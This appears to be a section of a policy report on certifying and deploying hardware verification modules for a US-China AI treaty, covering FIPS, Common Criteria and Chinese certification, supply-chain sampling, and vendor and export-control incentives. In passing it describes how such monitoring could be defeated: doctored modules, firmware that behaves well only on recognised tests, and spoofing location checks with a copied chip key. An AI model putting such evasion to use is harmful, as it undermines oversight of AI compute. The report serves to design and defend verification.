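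Common Criteria is a broader framework for evaluating products from smart cards to firewalls. Governments, companies and laboratories write a "protection profile" for each type of product, listing the threats it must resist, so the requirements differ between types. A licensed laboratory evaluates the product and a national body issues the certificate. The evaluation assurance levels, EAL1 to EAL7, indicate how thoroughly the laboratory examined the product, so a higher level does not necessarily mean a more secure product. An evaluation can take from a few months to well over a year.

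Members of the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement accept one another's certificates. Common Criteria India's *International Partners* distinguishes between authorising members, which issue certificates, and consuming members, which only accept them. The authorising members include the United States, Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Spain and Sweden. The consuming members include the United Kingdom, Israel and Cyprus, whose Digital Security Authority joined in July 2025. China is not a member.

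Even members recognise each other's certificates only up to a fairly low level. According to Common Criteria's *Certified Products*, recognition covers EAL1 and EAL2, or up to EAL4 if the product meets a protection profile developed by an approved international group. Without such a profile, a certificate for EAL3 or above counts as EAL2. Spain's certification body, CCN, part of the country's intelligence service, certified a Huawei software library at EAL4+ after an evaluation that ended in 2023. The library had no protection profile, so other members would treat the certificate as EAL2.

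At EAL2, the laboratory looks for weaknesses that an attacker with basic skills and equipment could exploit, and at EAL4 it assumes a somewhat better attacker. A treaty module would have to withstand a state's intelligence service, and the arrangement's members have not agreed to trust one another's laboratories to test for that. European Union countries recognise certificates at higher levels under their own scheme, which CSEC, the Swedish certification body, runs alongside the wider arrangement.

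### China's commercial cryptography certification

China introduced its current certification scheme for commercial encryption products in 2020. Manufacturers had previously needed a government permit for each model, but a new law replaced the permit with voluntary certification, according to Inside Privacy's *China Issued the Commercial Encryption Product Certification Catalogue*. Products that affect national security, the economy or the public interest still need a certificate, Li (2025) reported for China's state broadcaster. By September 2025, the scheme covered 32 types of product, and certification bodies had issued more than 6,000 certificates.

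The PCIe cryptographic card is the product type closest to a treaty module. The scheme's first product catalogue (2020) requires these cards to meet a technical specification for the card, a standard for its programming interface (GM/T 0018) and a security standard (GM/T 0028), so one certificate covers both conformance and security.

Under China's *Commercial Cryptography Product Certification Rules* (2020), the certification body decides which tests to run, how many samples to use and which laboratory to send them to. It then inspects the factory, including its security and its ability to make every unit the same. The certificate lasts five years, during which inspectors can visit without warning and take samples from the production line or the market. FIPS 140-3 has no comparable factory inspection, so the Chinese scheme is the better model for this part of a treaty.

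Chinese laboratories need approval from the State Cryptography Administration. Its rules for testing institutions (2023) require a laboratory to have existed for at least two years and to have spent at least one of them testing network security. A company with foreign investors can apply if it also follows China's investment rules.

| | FIPS 140-3 | Common Criteria | China's scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
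| Who writes the requirements | NIST, mostly from ISO/IEC 19790 | Governments, companies and laboratories, for each product type | Chinese authorities, partly from ISO/IEC 19790 |
| Who tests | Accredited laboratories | Licensed laboratories | Laboratories approved by the State Cryptography Administration |
| Who issues the certificate | The American and Canadian governments | A national certification body | An approved certification body |
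| Time needed | 18 to 30 months by one estimate, probably less now | A few months to well over a year | Each certification body sets its own deadlines |
| Factory inspection | No | At higher levels | Yes, with later visits |

These rules could affect American inspectors who brought modules to China. Since August 2025, three Chinese agencies have jointly overseen the use of cryptography in critical infrastructure under a regulation from the State Cryptography Administration (2025). If China classes its AI data centres as critical infrastructure, the modules would fall under that regulation unless a treaty exempted them.

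Some Chinese companies already submit products to the American scheme. In late November 2026, government reviewers were working on modules from Alibaba Cloud, Hikvision and Feitian, and laboratories were testing others from Beijing Infosec and Beijing JN TASS. Hikvision's module was under review even though US law bars federal agencies from buying the company's surveillance equipment, so NIST can evaluate a Chinese company's product without committing the government to trust it.

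### Two lists of approved algorithms

American and Chinese rules for cryptographic modules both derive from ISO/IEC 19790, but they permit different algorithms. The British certifier BSI explains that the international standard takes algorithms from an approved list, which each country can replace with its own, and deliberately does not test their strength. NIST keeps the American lists online so it can change them quickly, according to its *CMVP-Approved Security Functions and Methods*. China's version, *GM/T 0028-2014* (2014), replaces the international list with Chinese-approved standards. atsec's *Update on the IT Security Standards in China* names the main Chinese algorithms.

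| Purpose | Typical American choice | Chinese choice |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption | AES | SM4 |
| Hashing | SHA-2 or SHA-3 | SM3 |
| Signatures | ECDSA | SM2 |

A module that passes in one country could therefore fail in the other even if its design has no flaws. One certificate in sec-certs' *Comparing certificates* explicitly excludes the Chinese algorithms from the evaluation.

A treaty module could use both sets. Each record would contain a SHA-256 hash and an SM3 hash of the same traffic, each 32 bytes long, with a signature of each type. To substitute false data, the prover would have to match both hashes, so the verifier is safe if either algorithm is sound. But an inspector who found a way to extract information from just one of the hashes could learn secrets, so the prover would have to trust both algorithms. A second hash would probably fit on the FPGA, since SHA-3 would use less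 than half of it by Cankaya's estimate.

### How nuclear inspectors get equipment approved

The United States and China both let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect selected civilian nuclear sites, and its inspectors already use approved equipment in both countries. The agency tests and authorises each type of instrument before inspectors rely on it, and outside experts look for ways to defeat its seals and data protection.

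The nuclear test-ban treaty has more detailed rules for individual pieces of equipment. Under its protocol, member states approve a list of equipment for on-site inspections. The treaty organisation's staff certify that they have calibrated, maintained and protected each item, and attach seals. When inspectors arrive, the host can check the documents and seals and exclude anything that doesn't match. The treaty has not entered into force, so inspectors have only practised this in exercises. But the organisation has certified permanent monitoring stations in the United States and China, and these stations sign the data they send.

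These are useful precedents for letting an international body approve equipment, although a seismic station records ground vibrations, not the host's confidential messages. A warhead inspection is closer to the AI case. Arms-control specialists use "certification" for the host's check that the equipment is safe and leaks nothing, and "authentication" for the inspector's check that it is genuine and the host can't fake its readings.

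The host may worry that an inspector who examines a unit in private has hidden a transmitter in it, while the inspector may worry that the host will tamper with the unit afterwards. A common solution is to make spare copies. Each side picks some at random to take home and dismantle, and neither is ever alone with the units that go into service.

In an American data centre, Chinese inspectors would authenticate the module and the American operator would certify it. In a Chinese data centre, the roles would be reversed. If both countries use the same module, each has to both authenticate and certify it. If each side brings its own devices, as in the gateway that Cankaya and colleagues propose, the inspectors already trust their device, so it only needs the host's certification.

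### One supplier from application to withdrawal

Suppose a company in Singapore wants to sell a module that records hashes on 100-gigabit links at the edge of data centres. No treaty body exists to approve it, so the procedure described here borrows from existing schemes.

The company applies to a joint secretariat and submits its source code, circuit design, parts list, factory addresses and the names of its owners. The secretariat fixes the exact version the laboratories will test. Harack and colleagues favour narrow-purpose verification hardware, which would make this stage easier. A module that only hashes traffic gives a laboratory much less to examine than one that also enforces rules.

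An American laboratory and a Chinese one then test samples at the same time. Both run the published conformance tests, and each adds some secret ones so that the company cannot build a module that behaves well only during tests it recognises. If the laboratories disagree about a hash, anyone can recalculate it. Each laboratory also compiles the firmware from the source code. If both resulting files match the company's bit for bit, the company has not added anything to the compiled version.

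The security evaluation is harder to share. A laboratory that finds a flaw could tell only its own country's intelligence service, and the other laboratory might not find the same flaw. Aarne and Petrie suggest letting independent researchers obtain randomly chosen devices to attack, which would make it more likely that somebody reports the problem. A laboratory could also invent a flaw to keep a supplier out, so the treaty should require the laboratory to demonstrate the attack to engineers from both states.

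Next, inspectors from both states audit the factory. They compare the production line with the approved design, check that workers load the firmware the laboratories compiled, and watch modules generate their own keys. They can return unannounced, as inspectors can under the Chinese rules.

The company has an order for 3,000 modules but makes 3,600, so that each state can pick 300 at random and take them apart. If someone has doctored 36 of the modules, or 1%, each state has about a 96% chance of picking at least one, without relying on the other's sample. The state still has to recognise a doctored module when it takes one apart. At $4,000 for each module's FPGA, the 600 extra modules add $2.4 million to an order whose FPGAs cost $12 million. The company ships the rest in sealed packaging to randomly assigned data centres, where inspectors check the seals, serial numbers and firmware before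 installing the modules.

A year later, a researcher finds a flaw in the firmware and the company writes a fix. Ordinary certification works badly here because a FIPS certificate covers only the version that the laboratory tested. NIST's *FIPS Validation and Updates, Patches, and CVEs* explains that the flawed version therefore stays validated, while the repaired one is not. The American scheme has had a faster route for publicly listed vulnerabilities. Under the previous standard, according to atsec's *Zen or the Art of FIPS Certificate Maintenance*, the laboratory repeated only the relevant tests and NIST waived its fee. If more than 30% of the security-related parts had changed, the vendor had to start again.

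A treaty could use a similar shortcut with a deadline. The two laboratories might have 14 days to compile the new firmware, review the changed lines and repeat the conformance tests. Meanwhile, the verifier would keep accepting records from the old version but recompute more of them. Once the laboratories approved the fix and the parties signed it, operators would have a few weeks to install it before the verifier began rejecting the old version's records.

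In the third year, inspectors discover that the company has submitted identical quality reports for several different batches. In a similar real case, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) found in 2026 that 33 American electronics approvals had relied on identical reports from one testing company, SLG-CPC, often for completely different products. SLG-CPC admitted submitting falsified reports.

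The secretariat suspends the Singapore company's certificate, announces this publicly and stops deliveries. Inspectors replace the installed modules with a second supplier's, because just removing them would leave the data centres unmonitored. At 100 modules a day, this takes a month. Inspectors also check a larger sample of the old records against the operators' stored data. Any hash that matches is still good evidence, but a doctored module might have left some traffic out. If the audit confirms the fraud, the secretariat withdraws the certificate and both sides watch the old modules being destroyed. This process requires the treaty to have at least two approved suppliers from the start.

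### Whether each state needs to accept the other's laboratories

In this example, neither state has to rely on the other's claims. The alternative is mutual recognition, in which each state accepts certificates from the other's laboratories. Recent events make that look unlikely. On 29 October 2026, the FCC voted to stop recognising all test laboratories in China from December 2028. Its chair, Brendan Carr, said 82% of electronics were tested in China in 2025 and only about 4% in the United States, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *FCC bans Chinese labs from testing US electronics* (2026).

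Each government blames the other for the lack of a mutual recognition agreement. The FCC says China denies American laboratories equal treatment. China's commerce ministry says it repeatedly proposed talks on mutual recognition and Washington responded negatively, according to Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to revoke FCC restrictions on China-based testing, certification bodies* (2026). For decades until 2015, the FCC accepted only laboratories in the United States or in countries with a recognition agreement. It then dropped that condition, and laboratories in countries without an agreement came to do more than three quarters of the testing. The dispute concerns phones and cameras, and a treaty module would be far more sensitive.

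Neither state is therefore likely to rely on the other's security evaluations. But a treaty doesn't need mutual recognition if both states test every design. At ABI Research's figure of $200,000 per evaluation, two would cost $400,000, or $133 for each of the Singapore company's 3,000 modules. Evaluations that assume a state attacker would cost more, but even at ten times the price, the two would add $1,333 per module, a third of the cost of the FPGA. If the two laboratories work in parallel, testing takes only as long as the slower one needs.

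Testing by both sides would also address most of the FCC's concerns. Carr warned that Chinese laboratories see confidential information about products months before release and could let insecure equipment into the American market. But the design of a treaty module would already be public, and a module that a Chinese laboratory wrongly passed would still have to pass an American laboratory's tests.

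The main drawback is that each state gets a veto, since either could delay a module indefinitely by asking for more tests. Keeping the last approved module in use until both laboratories finish would be better than approving the new one automatically after a deadline, because a laboratory may have good reasons for needing longer. Each state would also want the other's approval for its own modules, so one that stalled without good reason could expect the other to do the same. The first module would have no approved predecessor, so the states should agree on it before the treaty's limits take effect.

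Mutual recognition could still save work on conformance tests, because their results are easy to check. If one country's laboratory falsified 5% of its results, the other country would have a 95% chance of discovering this by repeating 60 randomly chosen tests. The two countries could therefore accept each other's conformance results for routine firmware updates and continue to do their own security evaluations.

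## What chip vendors and cloud operators gain and lose

Governments can approve a module, but private companies own most of the data centres that would house it. Chip designers also hold documents and keys that some verification methods depend on. A state could order its companies to cooperate, but it would probably get more complete documents and fewer delays from companies that expected to benefit.

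Chip vendors and cloud operators would have to support a neutral interface, meaning the published connection points, data formats and documents that let one module work on every vendor's hardware. What each company would have to do depends on the verification method.

### Whose consent each method needs

| Method | Chip designer | Data-centre operator | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power meter on a rack or building | Not needed | Needed | None |
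| Tap at the edge of the data centre | Not needed | Needed | Customers, whose messages the operator would store |
| Tap on links between racks | Needed to interpret samples, or if the chip hides its encryption keys | Needed | Customers |
| Tap on the scale-up network | Needed, at least for the link's specification | Needed | Perhaps a retimer maker |
| Replacement management card | Needed for private sensor data | Needed | Server maker |
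| Replacement network card | Needed only to read accelerator memory | Needed | Customers, if the card records their data |
| Recomputation | Not needed if the verifier can buy or imitate the chip | Needed, to keep the records | The developer who owns the model |
| On-die attestation | Needed for keys, certificates and firmware | Needed, to pass on the request | None |

Every method needs the operator's cooperation, but a verifier could install meters and edge taps without asking NVIDIA or Huawei. Amazon already uses some of this freedom by fitting its own network cards in NVIDIA's racks.

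Smaller operators such as neoclouds, which buy GPUs mainly to rent them out, may have less freedom than the table suggests. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that NVIDIA wants to see a neocloud's customer list, and how much capacity each customer needs, before it allocates any chips. NVIDIA can also take chips back if the data centre falls behind schedule. NVIDIA declined to comment. A neocloud waiting for its next allocation would probably hesitate to install a device that NVIDIA disliked, even if its contract allowed it. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are in a stronger position because they buy in huge volumes and design their own accelerators.

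Operators also need their customers' agreement. An edge tap requires the operator to store customers' prompts and answers for later checks. Recomputation would also require the model's weights, which often belong to a developer renting the machines. Operators would have to rewrite their contracts, and the first to do so could lose customers to competitors without taps.

### When rivals have shared an interface

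Chip companies have shared interfaces before, usually to win customers. The Open Accelerator Module began with large buyers, including China's Baidu, so American and Chinese companies have already agreed on the size, power supply and socket of an AI accelerator. AMD and Intel adopted it while both were trying to take business from NVIDIA. NVIDIA kept its own format, presumably because customers wanted its chips whatever the socket. Vendors probably found the standard easier to accept because each could keep its own link protocol.

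UALink is more ambitious because it standardises the protocol itself. AMD, Google, Intel, Meta, Microsoft and others announced the project in May 2024, and in April 2025 the group published its first full specification, which covers systems of up to 1,024 accelerators. But members commit to very little. Google still connects its TPUs over its own links. Amazon, also a member, announced in December 2025 that its Trainium4 chip would support NVIDIA's competing NVLink Fusion. Broadcom helped announce UALink and then promoted Ethernet for the same job.

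In May 2025, NVIDIA announced NVLink Fusion, a programme for licensing its NVLink interface. Qualcomm and Fujitsu were among the first companies to sign up. In September 2025, NVIDIA agreed to invest $5 billion in Intel, which will make processors that connect over NVLink. Companies will evidently build on a rival's private interface if it brings them business. But NVIDIA decides who gets a licence. It could refuse the maker of a treaty module, and US export law might oblige it to refuse a Chinese maker.

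In August 2025, a month before it published the Unified Bus specification, Huawei announced plans to open the source code of CANN, the software that runs its Ascend chips. American export controls keep Huawei from using the most advanced factories, so it competes by joining more chips together and needs other companies to build parts for its systems. No large American vendor seems to have adopted Unified Bus. The United States added Huawei to the Entity List, its trade blacklist, in 2019, and American companies need a licence to send it controlled technology. Since 2020, the rules have made an exception for some technology that companies share while writing standards, so American engineers may find it easiest to work legally with Huawei on a module through a standards body.

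None of these companies opened an interface to let a foreign government monitor its customers. A module would require fewer changes if it relied on the management messages and Ethernet links that cloud companies already want vendors to share than if it needed its own connection to the chip.

### What the companies would give up

Disclosure would probably worry NVIDIA most. If Chinese inspectors received the NVLink specification, NVIDIA would have to assume that Huawei's engineers could get it too. Huawei would have the same worry about documents it gave American inspectors, though less about Unified Bus, which it has already published. An agreement could limit the damage by requiring disclosure only of what a module needs, such as the packet boundaries on NVLink.

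Engineering costs would recur with each new generation of AI chips, which NVIDIA now releases about once a year. The module might need changes each time, and the vendor would have to supply early samples and test the module with the new chips. Otherwise, customers could not yet install the new machines in a monitored data centre. The cost per accelerator would probably be higher for AMD, which sells fewer accelerators than NVIDIA.

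A module on the network card could stop work if it failed. Suppose that a data centre has 100,000 accelerators, which cost $30,000 each, and the operator writes them off over four years:

100,000 × $30,000 ÷ (4 × 8,760 hours) = about $86,000 per hour

An hour's stoppage would waste that much, not counting electricity, the building or penalties owed to customers. The operator, the chip vendor and the module's maker could blame one another for the stoppage. Chip vendors might also refuse warranty claims on servers that inspectors had opened. A contract would have to settle liability and warranty coverage before anybody installed the first module.

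A neutral interface could also weaken lock-in by making chips from different vendors easier to manage together. NVIDIA has the most to lose from this. AMD could gain, because customers are more likely to try its chips if they are easy to add.

### What they could get in return

IFP, an American think tank, compares hardware verification to the odometer. Before cars had odometers, buyers could not tell how far a used car had travelled and were reluctant to buy. Hardware verification could similarly let a cloud company prove that it was running the model a customer had paid for, and let a developer prove that a model had passed a safety test. IFP has on-chip mechanisms in mind, but an external module with recomputation could also support the claim about which model was running.

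Protection against theft could be worth even more. If the gateway that Cankaya and colleagues propose left faked hardware failures as the only way to smuggle data out, a thief could extract about 1,250 bits a day. Stealing a terabyte of model weights at that rate would take more than 17 million years. The real protection would be weaker, because nobody has built the complete gateway and a thief might find a cable that bypasses it. But developers already worry about theft and might pay for even a partial defence.

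Most of this benefit would go to AI developers and cloud companies, while chip designers would bear much of the burden of disclosure. IFP expects that the industry won't build such technology on its own, or at least not in time for the data centres now being built, because no single company has the right mix of skills, resources and incentives. Google is a partial exception. It designs its own accelerators, runs them in its own data centres and develops the models, so it would receive more of the benefits.

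The last two columns of the table below are inferences from each company's conduct.

| Company | What it has done | Likely main cost | Likely main gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | Licenses NVLink instead of publishing it, and requires monitoring software of some customers | Disclosure that helps rivals, and weaker lock-in | Faster approval of foreign sales, and an answer to accusations of backdoors |
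| AMD | Uses open module formats and backs UALink | Engineering time | Customers who find it easier to leave NVIDIA |
| Huawei | Has published its link specification | Revealing how its chips work and how many it has | Trust from foreign customers |
| Google | Helped to write common management rules, but publishes little about its TPU boards | A rival state's devices in its own data centres | Proof for users of its private AI services |
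| Large cloud operators | Push vendors towards common management interfaces | Stoppages, and customers' objections | One monitoring system for every chip, and evidence for export licences |

### NVIDIA's location software and the Chip Security Act

NVIDIA has changed its approach to monitoring considerably since 2025. That August, its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that controls wired into a chip would be a permanent flaw, but defended software that customers install knowingly. Later that year, the company announced Fleet Intelligence as optional monitoring software. It became generally available for free in May 2026, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026). On 30 November, NVIDIA announced an expanded export-compliance programme. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that every neocloud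 outside the United States will now have to use the software.

Fleet Intelligence checks a GPU's identity cryptographically and estimates its location. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), it uses data from the server and the delay in communications. The delay sets a limit on distance because light in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond:

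maximum distance in kilometres = 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds

A GPU that answers a computer in Singapore within 5 milliseconds must be less than 500 kilometres away. It can't be in Hong Kong, about 2,600 kilometres away, because an answer from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. An operator can delay the answer to make a chip look further away, but can't make it look closer. But the check assumes that the answer comes from the right chip, so anyone with a copy of the chip's key could answer from Singapore while the chip worked elsewhere.

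NVIDIA says its monitoring software covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. That is about 0.5% of Epoch AI's worldwide chip count, which includes other vendors' chips. The software works only with NVIDIA's GPUs and can provide data for US government audits, so a Chinese verifier would have little reason to rely on it. Knowing a chip's location also doesn't show whether it is training a forbidden model.

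The US Congress may soon make some kind of tracking compulsory. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips shipped abroad. On 3 December 2026, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that he had not signalled support for them before. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that leaders in both chambers had already agreed to include the bills and that Scott's approval was the last one needed. Congress had not passed the defence bill by 4 December, but it has passed one every year for more than half a century.

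The act might not require any change to the chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three options in the draft: data centre inspections, company statements, and signals from the GPU. Commerce could choose a mild version, similar to an audit, or a strict one, similar to Fleet Intelligence.

NVIDIA's view of the strict version is unclear, and the company seems not to have publicly endorsed a rule that would build location checks into the chip. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which it belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, told *MIT Technology Review* that NVIDIA's staff had said privately that of course the company could do it. Foster wants the bill to pass and has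 nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to the magazine. Still, the new requirement for neoclouds makes it harder to argue that location checks are impossible.

Political pressure probably explains much of NVIDIA's change. The company announced the requirement three days before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified to Scott's committee. Huang conceded there that smugglers were taking computers with NVIDIA chips into China, but maintained that the company had complied with export controls (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). In his opening statement, Scott asked whether such companies could be trusted without "perpetual oversight" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). A year earlier, NVIDIA had lobbied, with White House support, to remove a different chip bill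 from the defence package, a campaign that Senator Jim Banks said cost $5 million.

GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis, which sell tracking technology, told congressional leaders in a letter that better verification would increase chip sales and speed up export approvals, according to Sputnik, a Russian state news agency relaying an NBC report. These companies would profit from the act, so their letter is weak evidence that sales would rise. Their argument also works only if governments reward verification. The AI Overwatch Act, another bill in the package, would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Unless that ban had an exception for monitored chips, NVIDIA could not win back those sales by proving how its Chinese customers used the chips.

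### The November export rule as leverage

The US government has more influence over data centres in other countries. Its export rule of 19 November 2026 covers sites outside the United States that supply Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12 million TPP of computing. That is about 757 H200s, or 200 Blackwell Ultras (fewer than three NVL72 racks). Morrison Foerster explains that the limit also applies to the total across "linked" data centres that share work, so an operator can't avoid it by splitting a customer's chips among them. Operators already above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

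The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the US government thinks chips are likely to be diverted. Companies headquartered in the US do not need these licences if the required reports are filed, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The burden therefore falls mainly on foreign operators, so Amazon, Google and Microsoft have less reason to accept a verification module.

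An exemption could make a module useful to the operators that the rule does affect. The rule does not require a licence for "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products or videos that users see. ByteDance could therefore rent a large cluster in Malaysia to recommend videos without a licence, but would need one to train a language model there. The two jobs can use the same chips, so an operator that claimed the exemption might want independent evidence of what the chips were doing. Power meters and network taps could help, but researchers would first have to test them on recommender systems.

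More evidence can also create legal risk. Exporters need a licence when they have "knowledge" that a data centre will exceed the limit, and US export law counts awareness of a high probability as knowledge. Monitoring could help an operator show that it complied, but it could also reveal a customer's violation that the operator would then have to act on. Deliberately avoiding the information is no defence, so a careful operator still has more to gain than to lose from good records.

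Sellers seem willing to accept monitoring in return for approval. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at the American server company International Computer Concepts, told Martin that the new rules were another hurdle for honest customers in Malaysia, but that his company would promise to use Fleet Intelligence if that would help get chips approved.

NVIDIA is adding its own conditions for cloud companies. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that those in the region must join its monitoring programme to become official partners. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* that NVIDIA has also told foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China. A vendor with scarce chips can evidently impose monitoring much faster than a legislature can. NVIDIA could require a neutral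 module just as quickly if its government made that worthwhile.

### Chinese purchasing policy

Chinese policy has pushed buyers towards domestic chips. Reuters reported in November 2025 that the authorities had told state-funded data centres to stop using foreign AI chips, and that sites less than 30% complete had to remove any they had already installed. The *Financial Times* reported the same month that some local governments were cutting electricity bills by up to half for large data centres that used domestic chips, which need more power for the same work. The government has also discouraged private companies from buying several NVIDIA products, including the H20 after the dispute over alleged backdoors.

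Chinese companies still want NVIDIA's chips. They requested 3.4 million American chips in the six months to May 2026. At $30,000 each, those would have cost about $102 billion, though buyers who expect rationing often ask for more than they need. NVIDIA's sales in China were $2.4 billion last quarter, all from less advanced chips, and it has told investors to expect no revenue there.

Much of the demand has moved abroad. *Nvidia chip export loophole clouds US-China AI summit talks* (Pao, 2026) cites a *New York Times* investigation of Aivres, the American subsidiary of the Chinese server maker Inspur. Aivres exported more than $3 billion of computers with Blackwell chips to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026. The machines ended up serving Chinese customers, including ByteDance and Alibaba. These companies might welcome a neutral module if it let them keep renting such chips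 legally. Beijing might be less enthusiastic, because easier access to NVIDIA's chips would reduce demand for Huawei's.

Huawei has little commercial reason to accept a verification module in China, where policy already favours its products. A module might help it abroad by reassuring customers who fear Chinese backdoors. But the US government warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world could break American export law, and a module would not remove that risk. Huawei's cooperation therefore depends mostly on instructions from Beijing.

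### Procurement, export conditions, subsidies and treaties

Export conditions can change behaviour quickly. NVIDIA announced its requirement for neoclouds 11 days after the November rule took effect. The Commerce Department could offer faster licences to data centres with an approved external module, whichever vendor's chips they used. This would give engineers practice at real sites and give operators a reason to pay for the equipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the rule to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. Pao reported in September that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was expected to lead the American side in AI talks with China, so the Treasury could also offer to relax the rule in those talks.

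But export conditions do not cover Huawei's Ascend chips in China or GPUs in the United States, where a treaty would most need evidence. Beijing is also likely to see any module that arrives with an American licence as a tool of containment, even if its design is public.

Procurement rules could cover some of those domestic data centres. American agencies could buy AI services only from companies whose data centres accept the module, and Beijing could set the same condition for state-funded sites that use Huawei's chips. Vendors already respond to similar requirements, such as FIPS 140-3 certification, and the Open Accelerator Module, which large buyers created, is another precedent. But a company can keep separate data centres for government work and leave the rest unmonitored. The rules would work best for features that are cheaper to include in every server than in a few, such as a standard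 connector and a documented management interface.

Subsidies suit research that no company wants to pay for alone. IFP proposes a three-year public programme, costing about $30 million, to build a working prototype that industry would then turn into a product. Cankaya estimates that the same sum would buy the parts for edge taps, which are among the simplest equipment, at 33 data centres with 200,000 GPUs each. Subsidies would not overcome NVIDIA's objections to publishing NVLink, or reassure an operator who expected to lose customers. But a government could pay for the first installations and accept liability for faults while companies learnt how often they occur.

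A treaty mandate is the only one of these measures that could bind NVIDIA, AMD, Google, Huawei and the cloud companies at once. If every operator had to install taps, customers could not avoid them by switching to a competitor. NVIDIA and Huawei could also hand over matching sets of documents on the same day, so neither would expose its designs first. Each government would still need domestic laws to compel its companies, and passing them could take years.

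The Chemical Weapons Convention is an encouraging precedent, because it opened private plants to international inspection with the American chemical industry's support. The convention restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries that have not joined, and the industry estimated that it could lose $600 million a year in exports if the United States stayed out. Companies also helped work out how inspectors could visit plants without learning trade secrets. An AI treaty could similarly use trade as an incentive, by making it easier to sell accelerators to countries that accept the module.

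That offer would appeal to NVIDIA and AMD, and to Chinese cloud companies that want their chips. Huawei would gain less and would face more competition at home, so Beijing might ask for something in return, such as an end to the American warning against using Huawei's Ascend chips abroad. Both governments would also have to decide who pays when a module fails. At the rate calculated above, a day's stoppage at a site with 100,000 accelerators would waste about $2 million of hardware time, which a joint insurance fund could easily cover. Compensating a developer for a stolen model would be much harder, because nobody could return the secret and the two sides might never agree on whose device leaked it.
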